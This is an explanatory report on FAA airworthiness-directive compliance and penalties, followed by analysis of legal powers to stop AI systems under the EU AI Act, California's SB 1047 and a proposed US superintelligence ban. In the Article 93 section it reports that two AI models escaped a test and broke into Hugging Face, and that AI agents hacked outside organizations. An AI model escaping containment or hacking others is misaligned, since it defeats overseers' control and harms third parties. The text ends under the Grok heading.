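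A complete record for an aircraft that doesn't comply is more dangerous than an incomplete record for one that does, because it gives everyone a reason to stop looking. A mechanic may do the work wrongly and sign for it in good faith, as happened in the American Airlines wiring case. Another mechanic may also disturb correct work later, during ordinary maintenance. In both cases, the status list would still show that the work was done.

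For this reason the FAA recommends that airlines also look at the aircraft. They should identify the ADs whose work is most likely to change during normal maintenance and keep checking that work, while random samples may be enough for other ADs. An airline that did the work before the AD came out may also need to examine the aircraft, since the old paperwork may not show details such as whether a wire follows the required route.

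Outside inspectors do not always examine the work itself. In Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Major Update to Aircraft Records AC*, a writer recalls FAA inspectors checking tool calibration labels, part identification and signs at a repair station, but rarely raising the question of workmanship. One writer's recollection is weak evidence about the agency as a whole. But labels and signatures are much quicker to check than a repair behind a panel, so many inspectors may well concentrate on them.

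### False entries

Until November 2025, section 43.12 prohibited false entries in the records that part 43 requires. The FAA then replaced it and similar rules with sections 3.403 and 3.405. The FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) explains the new sections. They also apply to part 91, which previously had no falsification rule of its own, so they now clearly cover a private owner who invents an entry in the AD status list.

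Section 3.403 prohibits intentionally false or fraudulent statements, fraudulent alterations and knowing omissions of material facts. A statement is intentionally false if it misstates a material fact and the person making it knows it is untrue. The FAA took this test from a 1976 appeals court decision, *Hart v. McLucas*. Fraud also requires that the person intended to deceive and that someone acted in reliance on the statement.

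In the Ace Pilot Training case, the repair station noted that it had "checked" all ADs on a Piper with overdue hoses. Under the current rule, that note would be intentionally false if the person who wrote it knew that nobody had checked, but an honest mistake if that person had checked and misread the hours. The Administrator's decision did not settle which it was.

If someone deliberately falsifies a document, the FAA may impose a civil penalty or take away any certificate the person holds, even one unrelated to that document. AOPA's *Falsification rulemaking* gives the example of a woman who lies on a medical application and could lose her flight school's certificate as well as her pilot certificates.

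The FAA originally proposed to prohibit unintentional errors too. Airlines, pilots and repair stations objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The agency relented, and under section 3.405 a person who makes an honest error can lose only an approval that depended on it.

The new rules exclude part 39. This hardly matters for AD records, because mechanics make them under part 43 and owners keep them under part 91. But operators submit AMOC requests under part 39, so it is less clear what happens if an operator lies in one. Federal criminal law on false statements might still apply, but the FAA considers it an inadequate substitute for its own rules, which let the agency act against certificates without a criminal case.

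False records of inspections are probably the hardest to detect, because an inspection that finds nothing may leave no visible trace on the aircraft. If a mechanic falsely signs for a new hose, anyone who opens the engine cover can see that the old one is still there. To show that an inspection never took place, an investigator would need other evidence, such as a flight log showing that the aircraft was in the air at the time.

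## How are violations found and punished?

Owners and operators keep the AD records themselves, so the FAA must look for violations or wait for someone to report one. In January 2002 an anonymous caller told an FAA inspector that a business jet in the Los Angeles area had missed an AD and was overdue for inspections and overhauls. American Air Network, a charter company with more than 30 aircraft, was responsible for tracking the jet's maintenance under a contract with its owner.

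The FAA's *In the Matter of American Air Network, Inc* (2008) describes the investigation. Two weeks after the call, inspectors visited the repair shop where the jet had been taken apart for a scheduled check. They copied boxes of records and later asked the company for the rest. The AD required the operator to inspect the battery cables for chafing every year unless it had rewired them. The last recorded inspection was in August 1995, more than five years before American Air Network began flying the jet. The company had sent original records to the owner without keeping copies. It maintained that mechanics had done some of the overdue work but could not account for the paperwork.

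An administrative law judge set a $49,000 penalty for the AD violation and 17 other counts, mostly late inspections and overhauls. The FAA Administrator upheld it in October 2008, more than six years after the call. The AD charge left out the company's first four months with the jet, because a company can ask to have charges dismissed if the violations happened more than two years before the FAA's notice. In the remaining ten months the jet made 383 landings. Even if the whole penalty had been for the battery cables, it would have been only about $128 per flight.

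### How large can a penalty be?

Section 46301 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* makes anyone who violates an AD liable for a civil penalty, which does not require a criminal conviction. The maximum penalty per violation depends on who the violator is. The amounts below took effect on December 30, 2024, and come from the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024).

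| Violator | Maximum per violation | Most the FAA can impose without going to court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company that is not a small business | $75,000 | $1.2 million |
| A small business | $17,062 | $50,000 for violations before May 16, 2024; no figure since |
| An individual, such as a private owner | $17,062 | $100,000 |
| A pilot or mechanic acting as one | $1,875 | $100,000 |

Congress raised the company limits in May 2024. Before that, a large airline faced at most $41,577 per violation, and the FAA could itself impose no more than $400,000. The wording for later violations mentions only individuals and larger companies, so the missing figure for small businesses looks like a drafting mistake.

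Each flight with an unmet AD counts as a separate violation, or each day does if no flights are involved. A large airline that made 42 such flights in a week could owe $3.15 million, and a captain who flew two of them could owe $3,750.

The FAA has to go to a federal district court if it wants more than $1.2 million from a large company. This limit applies to the amount in dispute, not the theoretical maximum, so the FAA could handle the 42-flight case itself by asking for $1.2 million or less. In April 2026, the FAA (2026) proposed a penalty of $304,272 against Southwest Airlines for failing to carry out all the required follow-up drug and alcohol tests on 11 employees. That case did not involve an AD, but it falls under the same penalty system and is small enough for the FAA to handle itself.

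In an in-house case, the FAA gives written notice and the company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal to the Administrator, who considers only whether the evidence supports the findings, whether the judge applied the law correctly, and whether the judge made a harmful error. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. Pilots and mechanics instead appeal to the NTSB, which can replace a fine with the suspension or revocation of their certificate.

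Few large cases get that far. The government may settle for less than it first demanded, and AIN's *FAA 'Willing to Accept' $10.2 Million from Southwest* (2008) reported that the FAA and the companies negotiate most civil penalties down.

### Does the accused have a right to a jury?

In 2024, the Supreme Court put many agencies' in-house penalties in doubt. It held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine people for securities fraud, because the Seventh Amendment gives them a right to a jury. The Court reasoned mainly that securities fraud closely resembles fraud under the common law, the old body of judge-made law. It left standing *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that allowed in-house fines for breaking workplace safety rules. Those rules were more like a detailed building code and did not come from the common law.

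The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since applied this distinction to the FAA in *Axalta Coating Systems LLC v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The FAA had fined a paint supplier $1,900 after the lid came off a four-liter can it sent by air freight. Chief Judge Chagares (2025) upheld the fine, reasoning that the packaging rules were technical requirements unknown to the common law. He rejected the argument by the company's supporters that the case was really about negligence because the penalty law refers to "reasonable care."

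The same reasoning should protect in-house penalties for AD violations. An AD closely resembles a building code in that it may specify details as small as the length of a sleeve on a wire. Section 39.7 also contains no reference to reasonable care, so an airline would find it even harder to present an AD violation as negligence.

Other appeals courts do not have to agree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), the Fifth Circuit puts more weight on whether Congress and the executive have historically been able to decide such matters without the courts. On that basis, it ruled that the health department could not fine a seller of unauthorized vapes in-house. American and Southwest are headquartered in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, so in-house fines against them may be more likely to be overturned.

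In *FCC v. AT&T*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that an agency may issue a penalty order without a jury if the order is not binding and the government must prove its case to a jury before collecting. The FAA's in-house orders probably don't meet this test, because Section 46301 bars a court that is collecting such a penalty from reexamining whether the company is liable or how much it owes. By September 2026 the Court had agreed to hear *Sun Valley*, a case about farm labor penalties that could clarify the rule.

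If the FAA lost its in-house powers, it could still pursue a large airline over thousands of flights, because a case of that size already belongs in a district court. Small cases would be harder, because a jury trial could easily cost more than the fine.

### Southwest's missed crack inspections

In March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed required inspections for fatigue cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made 59,791 flights without them since June 2006. Southwest reported this to the FAA but kept flying the planes for another eight days, making 1,451 more flights. Mechanics then found cracks on six of the planes, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008).

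Gary Kelly, who ran the airline, conceded that it had made a mistake, but said it had needed to reinspect only a small portion of the area the AD covered. Missing that portion was less alarming than skipping the entire inspection, but it still mattered, because more than one in eight of the aircraft had cracks.

The FAA office that oversaw Southwest knew about the lapse and let the flights continue, which it had no authority to do. An inspector may use judgment in deciding whether an aircraft complies with an AD, but cannot let the airline fly an aircraft found not to comply. Two inspectors from that office, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, became whistleblowers and testified before a House committee on April 3, 2008. Boutris said he had raised concerns about Southwest's AD compliance for years and that his supervisor had stopped him from acting on them. Members of Congress wanted to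 know whether the office had become too close to the airline.

The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty on March 6, 2008, almost a year after Southwest's report. Without the whistleblowers, the agency might well have closed the matter without a fine.

The two sides settled in 2009 for $7.5 million, in three annual installments. The FAA's announcement, published by AviationPros, explains that Southwest would owe another $7.5 million if it failed to meet 13 further requirements. The airline had to:

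- put 35 technical representatives at its maintenance contractors instead of 27;
- give FAA inspectors better access to its maintenance tracking information;
- appoint a head of quality assurance who was not also responsible for certification;
- rewrite all its FAA-approved manuals within a year.

Some of these measures went beyond what the regulations require. They were probably worth more to the FAA than the $2.7 million it gave up in the negotiations, because they addressed how the airline managed maintenance across its fleet.

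### Why would an airline report itself?

Since the late 1980s, the FAA has run a voluntary disclosure program for companies that find their own violations. An airline that reports a violation promptly, stops it at once and fixes the cause can normally avoid a civil penalty. Southwest had reported itself, but it did not meet these terms because it kept flying the affected planes for eight more days.

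The case for leniency is that inspectors can see very little of what an airline does. A major airline may process up to 300 AD-related maintenance actions a day. If it expected a fine for every mistake it reported, it would have a strong reason to fix mistakes without reporting them, and the FAA would not learn that other airlines might be making them too.

In *Airworthiness Directive 2006–15–15 Process Review Technical Report*, Ballough, Lee and colleagues (2009) credit the voluntary disclosure program with better communication and safety. The FAA had appointed their team to study the disruption of 2008. They point out that the commercial fatal accident rate fell by about 65 percent between 1997 and 2007. But airlines also installed better terrain-warning equipment in that period, so the fall is weak evidence for voluntary disclosure in particular. Four of the team's seven members worked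 for airlines, Boeing or the airlines' trade association, all of which had an interest in a less punitive FAA.

Critics in 2008 argued that airlines were using disclosure to escape penalties without fixing the underlying problems. This is a serious risk if the FAA accepts a report and doesn't check what happens next. In Southwest's case, checking the flight schedule would have shown that the violation was continuing.

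In 2015 the FAA extended the lenient approach with what it now calls its Compliance Program. Inspectors generally respond to honest mistakes with training, advice or improved procedures. They reserve legal enforcement for deliberate or reckless conduct, and for people who are unwilling or unable to correct the problem. If an airline misses an AD through a scheduling error, then stops flying the aircraft and corrects the schedule, it might pay no fine, even though every flight in the meantime broke section 39.7.

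### American's wire bundles

The Southwest scandal led the FAA to audit AD compliance at every US airline in March 2008. Inspectors soon found problems with American Airlines' McDonnell Douglas MD-80s. An AD gave airlines until March 5 to inspect a bundle of wires in the wheel well for chafing and install protective sleeves. Damaged wires could short-circuit and start a fire, or ignite vapor from the nearby fuel tanks.

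Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Proposes Its Largest-Ever Civil Penalty Against American Airlines* gives the sequence:

| Date in 2008 | Aircraft the FAA inspected | Aircraft that did not comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 25 | 2 | 2 |
| March 26, after American had done more work | 8 | 7 |
| April 7, after further work | 9 | 8 |

American's own mechanics inspected one more aircraft, which also failed. On April 8 the airline began grounding its MD-80s to check them again and redo the work. Between late March and mid-April, American and other MD-80 operators canceled about 3,450 flights. The FAA later concluded that 286 of American's aircraft had made 14,278 passenger flights while out of compliance.

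The agency proposed a $24.2 million penalty in 2010, more than two years after the grounding. American's spokesman told CNNMoney that there had never been a flight safety issue and that the airline would challenge the penalty.

American's parent company, AMR, filed for bankruptcy in November 2011, before the two sides had resolved the case. The FAA, which was also investigating the airline for other possible violations, hurried to file claims of up to $162.4 million before the creditors' deadline. The largest claim, for $39.3 million, alleged that American had flown Boeing 757s before finishing inspections and repairs. CBS News' *American Airlines settles safety claims for $24.9M* reports that AMR settled all the claims in 2013 for $24.9 million without admitting wrongdoing.

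The settlement did not assign a separate amount to the MD-80 case, but overall it came to about 15 cents for each dollar the FAA had claimed. At that rate, the MD-80 violations would have cost American about $3.7 million, or $260 per flight. The $24.9 million settlement was a general unsecured claim, according to Law360's *AMR Ends FAA Violation Allegations With $25M Claim*, so the FAA joined AMR's ordinary creditors. American also received credit for $4.7 million that the Postal Service and the Defense Department were holding.

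### How exact does the work have to be?

Nobody disputed that Southwest had missed inspections. American and the other MD-80 operators had done the wiring work, but inspectors found that it differed from the instructions in many small ways.

Ballough and colleagues blame some of this on the instructions. The AD had incorporated a Boeing service bulletin that went through several versions over two decades and covered four wiring layouts. The bulletin's text called for three washers where the drawing showed one, and some parts kits contained a size 8 nut for a size 10 screw. Several airlines had also modified aircraft before the AD existed, using the broader tolerances in their standard wiring manuals, and at least one never rechecked that work against the AD.

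Before 2008, an FAA inspector would typically have checked the paperwork and perhaps looked over the installation to see whether it met the AD's purpose. After the Southwest scandal, some inspectors brought rulers to check that the wire ties were exactly one inch apart. Airlines responded by requesting AMOCs on about 70 technical issues. Several asked not to hear about other airlines' requests, for fear that inspectors would use the requests as "hit lists."

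Ballough and colleagues sorted the inspectors' findings into five categories:

| Condition of the work | Share of findings | May the aircraft fly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The airline missed the deadline entirely | None | No |
| The airline tried, but the work was unacceptable | A few | No |
| The work differed from the AD but met its safety purpose | Nearly one-third | After the FAA approves an AMOC and the airline does any extra work |
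| The airline complied, but somebody later undid part of the work | A few | Same |
| The airline complied, with trivial discrepancies at most | Nearly two-thirds | Yes |

The team thought that in calmer times inspectors would have accepted 70 percent of the AMOC cases as compliant. If so, about nine in ten findings concerned details that the FAA would previously have ignored. No airline the team interviewed believed that the grounded aircraft had posed an immediate danger, and neither did Boeing or the FAA.

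The violations were still real. An operator normally has to get an AMOC before the deadline, so an aircraft that received one in April had been flying illegally since March 5. The team also found poor workmanship, and found that mechanics had departed from the AD without asking for approval. American failed most of the FAA's checks on April 7, after almost two weeks of trying to correct the work. Confusing instructions might explain those failures, but an airline that doesn't understand an AD can ask the FAA what it means before the deadline.

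A second report, *Airworthiness Directives Process Review Technical Report* (Ballough, Lee and colleagues, 2009), explains why small deviations matter more under an AD than elsewhere. Airlines' maintenance programs and approved equipment lists often let them fly with minor deviations from an aircraft's approved design, but ADs do not allow this.

Strict rules are easier to enforce consistently, because inspectors can measure compliance without guessing what the regulator intended. They also stop airlines from deciding for themselves which steps matter. But they work well only if the AD leaves out details that have nothing to do with safety. The team recommended that manufacturers write bulletins so that such details don't become mandatory. This seems better than telling inspectors to overlook them, because every airline would know in advance what it had to get right.

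### How often do airlines comply?

The 2008 audit produced a rare industry-wide compliance figure. Inspectors began with ten ADs for each type of aircraft an airline flew, then continued until they had checked 10 percent of the ADs that applied to it. They reviewed 5,628 ADs and found compliance in 98 percent of cases.

AviationPros' *FAA Announces Results of Compliance Audits, Updates Safety Commitments* adds that airlines resolved the other 2 percent before the aircraft flew again. But some of those aircraft could have made many illegal flights before the inspectors arrived, as American's had. The Daily Herald's *FAA investigating 11 air carriers on safety issues* reports that the FAA was investigating 17 cases at 11 airlines after the audit.

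The compliance rate is reassuring, but it has several limitations:

- Each AD counted once, however many aircraft it affected. An AD that an airline had missed on 200 aircraft would lower the rate no more than one it had missed on a single aircraft.
- In the first phase, inspectors examined the complete paperwork for at least one aircraft per AD, not for every aircraft. They could have missed work that someone had recorded but not done properly.
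- Airlines knew about the audit, and some may have corrected problems before an inspector found them.
- The audit covered airlines only. Private owners and small charter companies may do worse.

Even a low failure rate can also leave many ADs unmet. An airline with 500 aircraft may have to manage more than 3,000 ADs, so a 2 percent failure rate would leave about 60 unmet.

Even so, 98 percent compliance with directives is far above the 60 to 75 percent typical of car recalls. The first figure is a share of directives and the second a share of vehicles, but the gap is large enough to suggest that binding and inspecting professional operators works much better than writing to private owners.

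### Did fines or grounding do more?

When Southwest and American committed these violations, the maximum penalty for a large company was $25,000 per violation, a limit Congress set in 2003. The FAA proposed a small fraction of what the law allowed.

| | Southwest | American (MD-80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed penalty | $10.2 million | $24.2 million |
| Flights | 59,791 | 14,278 |
| Proposed penalty per flight | About $171 | About $1,695 |
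| Proposed penalty per aircraft | About $222,000 | About $85,000 |
| Theoretical maximum | About $1.49 billion | About $357 million |
| Proposed penalty as a share of the maximum | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The Southwest figures exclude the 1,451 flights after the discovery. Including them would lower the penalty to about $167 per flight, or less than $2 per passenger on a flight with 100 passengers. Southwest ended up paying even less.

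The FAA proposed ten times as much per flight for American as for Southwest, which is odd because Southwest had missed inspections and then found cracks. Part of the difference may be that Southwest had reported itself, while American had repeatedly failed the FAA's checks. But Southwest's proposed penalty was larger per aircraft. The FAA evidently did not multiply a fixed rate by the number of flights, and an airline would have had trouble predicting its penalty from either case.

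In both cases, the airline brought its aircraft into compliance long before any fine. Southwest finished its inspections within days of reporting the lapse, a year before the FAA proposed a penalty. American grounded its MD-80s and redid the wiring in April 2008, and its case ended five years later. Grounding clearly did more than fines to correct these aircraft. An airline can dispute a fine for years, but it loses revenue from a grounded aircraft every day until the repair is finished.

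The threat of penalties still helped to ground American's aircraft, and FAA inspectors did not have to physically stop them from flying. Once the inspectors had told the airline that its aircraft did not comply, it could not claim to be unaware, and each new flight would have added another violation.

The FAA also had a stronger threat, because it can suspend or revoke certificates when safety requires it. Suspending one aircraft's airworthiness certificate grounds that aircraft, while suspending an airline's operating certificate shuts down the whole business, including aircraft that comply with every AD. The FAA did not go that far with American, and the 2013 settlement stated that the agency had not found strong enough evidence to do so.

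Fines are mainly meant to prevent further violations, and it is hard to judge how well they do this. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that the FAA was proposing another penalty, of $12 million, against Southwest over repairs to the aluminum skins of its 737s. The alleged violations began in 2006, so some of them happened before Southwest paid its first fine. The claims against American covered 2007 to 2011, a period that included the grounding. American settled without admitting the allegations, but if they were accurate, neither the grounding nor the record fine was enough to make it careful about other maintenance work.

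Grounding also disrupts travel in a way that a fine does not. In April 2008, thousands of passengers lost their flights over wiring that the review team considered mostly close enough to the AD's requirements. A regulator can reduce that disruption by allowing a short, fixed period for correcting deviations that somebody competent has confirmed are harmless. The FAA can already do this through AMOCs. But in 2008, inspectors and managers were so worried about looking lenient that they hesitated to decide, and at one point Boeing heard that every AMOC for the MD-80 wiring would have to go through FAA headquarters.

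## Whom do existing powers to stop an AI system bind?

AI law has no close equivalent of section 39.7, which bans flying an aircraft that does not meet an AD. But some laws let an authority stop an AI system, and several governments have tried to do so. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which divides the power among four articles that bind different parties.

Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider is usually the developer. The Act's "operators" include providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so the word is much broader than in aviation law. The Act also regulates models separately from the systems built on them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models.

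| Power | Whom it binds | What they must do | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Not yet in force |
| Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Suspend use of a system that may be dangerous, and report it | Same | Not yet in force |
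| Article 79 | The "relevant operator" | Correct, withdraw or recall a system when a national authority orders it | Depends on national law and the underlying breach | In force, no known use |
| Article 93 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force, no known withdrawal or recall |

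For large companies, the higher of the two amounts is the limit.

### Duties that start without an order

Articles 20 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a medical device. Neither article requires a regulator to act first.

Under Article 20, providers must act if they consider, or "have reason to consider," that their system breaks the Act. The quoted words make this stricter than the FAA's section 21.3, under which a manufacturer has to report only what it has determined. A provider that wrongly concluded its system was fine, as Boeing did with the MD-11 bearing, could still be in breach if the evidence gave it reason to think otherwise.

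Article 26 is the part of the Act most like an AD, because it binds the user. A deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Nurses at one hospital notice that it ranks stroke patients too low. That hospital must stop using the system, but the other, where nobody has noticed, may continue. Article 20 may then require the provider to correct or disable the system and tell its customers, which would give the second hospital reason to stop too. An order like an AD would require both hospitals to act by the same deadline, whether or not they had noticed the fault or heard from the provider.

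Neither duty applies yet. The EU postponed both in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for high-risk systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring software, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

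Even then, the high-risk rules will mostly not cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. This is almost the reverse of an AD, which mainly targets aircraft already in service.

### What a national authority can order

Under Article 79, the authority that supervises AI products in a member state can stop a system in several steps:

1. It evaluates a system that it has sufficient reason to believe presents a risk.
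2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the operator does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The other countries and the Commission normally have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must follow it.

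The Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply of a system. A recall goes further and aims to have systems that customers already hold returned, taken out of service or disabled. The term "relevant operator" leaves the authority some choice about whom to order. It would normally choose the provider, or an importer if the provider is abroad, but a deployer is also an operator.

EU product-safety law also gives authorities a fallback against companies outside this list. If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, they can require content about a product to be removed from a website, and ultimately have internet companies restrict access to the site.

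Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, but most of the high-risk requirements it would enforce do not apply yet. For now, a national authority could use the article mainly against practices that the Act already prohibits, such as most software that infers employees' emotions at work, and against breaches of the new transparency rules.

Some countries may not have been ready to use this power. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for AI supervision, although the deadline was August 2025. This figure is from a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which somewhat reduces the dependence on national authorities.

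### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 is the closest thing the EU has to a power to halt AI. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" that providers comply with certain obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

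A provider that does not carry out a requested measure can be fined under Article 101, so compliance is not voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, which may avoid the need to withdraw the model.

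Article 93 does not bind cloud hosts or deployers. This matters little for a model that runs only on its provider's computers, because the provider can cut off every customer. With an open-weight model, the provider can take down its download page but cannot delete the copies others have made. A deployer that kept running such a copy would not violate Article 93, though its own product might break other parts of the Act.

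It is also doubtful whether the Commission could halt a model that the developer uses only internally. Its powers to restrict, withdraw and recall apply to models on the market, and Article 2 generally exempts research and testing before release. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, as 高 reported. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

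The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can also demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked additional questions of providers whose models pose systemic risks. Those requests and the investigation are much less severe than a recall, but by December the Commission had held its powers for only four months.

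### SB 1047 and the duty to be able to stop

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required companies to be able to shut a model down even if no one had ordered a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, as well as some expensive modifications of them. It placed the shutdown duty on two parties:

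- **Developers.** Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown." This meant stopping the training, the model itself and any modified versions, but only those the developer controlled.
- **Operators of computing clusters.** A company that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model had to be able to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. It also had to check who such customers were.

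The two duties overlapped, so if a developer refused to stop a model running on rented computers, the cluster's operator would have had the means to stop it. The operator might also have been able to stop someone else's copy of an open-weight model, which the developer's duty excluded. Neither duty would have covered a copy on a deployer's own machines.

The penalties were very unequal. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a developer faced up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. An operator of a computing cluster faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

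Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and companies would have had the technical means to obey it, but the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown. It was more like a rule that every aircraft must have brakes than like an AD.

Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

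### Whom would the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act bind?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most areas, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance.

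The bill has three main restrictions, and they do not all reach the same people.

| Restriction | Who would have to obey | What they could not do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Any person or entity | Develop or deploy it |
| Ban on systems with a "precursor" trait | Any person | Develop, possess, fund or deploy one |
| Temporary pause on advanced AI | Mainly developers | Continue developing systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |

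The second ban has the widest reach, because it includes possession and funding. The wording comes from Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece that quotes from the bill. A cloud host that stores a banned model for a customer arguably possesses it, and so does anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Investors could also be liable. The bill also covers internal deployment, so keeping a model in its own laboratory would not exempt a developer, though it might under Article 93.

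An office worker who uses a banned model through a website probably neither possesses nor deploys it. It is less clear whether the worker's employer does either, especially if the employer has built the model into its own products.

The traits include the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Another is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have announced in a press release that today's models can automate such research, and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading developers have already built. A court would give the bill's text more weight than the press release, but the text is broad enough to make that reading plausible. That reading is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would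 not pause all AI systems, unless enough ordinary systems have none of the traits.

Sanders's superintelligence ban would pause AI at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

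Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors' earlier summary also included a "corporate death penalty," presumably forced dissolution. The criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so the bill, unlike section 39.7, requires a guilty state of mind for at least those penalties.

The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

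### Four attempts to stop an AI service

Authorities that have actually tried to stop an AI service have relied on other powers, mostly from privacy, telecommunications and procurement law.

| Order | Who had to act | What stopped | What kept running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy against ChatGPT, March 2023 | The developer, OpenAI | ChatGPT in Italy, for about four weeks | ChatGPT in other countries; Microsoft's Bing chatbot in Italy |
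| Italy against DeepSeek, January 2025 | The developer, DeepSeek | New app downloads in Italy, which had ended a day earlier | Copies of the open-weight models |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines against Grok, January 2026 | Mainly internet providers | Ordinary access to Grok in each country, for days or weeks | Grok elsewhere, and for people who got around the blocks |
| US government against Anthropic, February 2026 | Users, namely federal agencies | Use of Claude at several agencies | Claude for private customers, and for the military during a phase-out |

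#### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. EU privacy law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring such an order.

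Although the order did not mention switching off a model, OpenAI blocked its chatbot in Italy because it could hardly offer it there without processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after publishing more information about its use of data, giving people a way to object and adding an age check. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for the underlying violations, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

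OpenAI obeyed within about a day, but that did not stop all use in Italy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output on the code-sharing site GitHub of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for getting around internet blocks. The study could not observe which programmers used those tools to reach ChatGPT, but the timing suggests that many regained access or found a substitute.

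The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on January 30, 2025. On January 28, it had asked the company what personal data it collected and where the data was stored. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on January 29. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this answer completely insufficient.

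The order was much less effective against DeepSeek than against OpenAI. People who had already installed the app could reportedly still use it at first. More importantly, DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone could run a copy without sending data to China. Microsoft had added R1 to its cloud service the day before the order. The Garante was concerned about how DeepSeek handled Italians' data, so it had no reason to pursue those copies. But if the model itself had been dangerous, an order to its developer would not have stopped any of them.

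In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged them under EU law to review the report and decide whether to remove the app. Removing an app prevents new installations but does not affect a website or downloaded model weights.

#### The blocks on Grok

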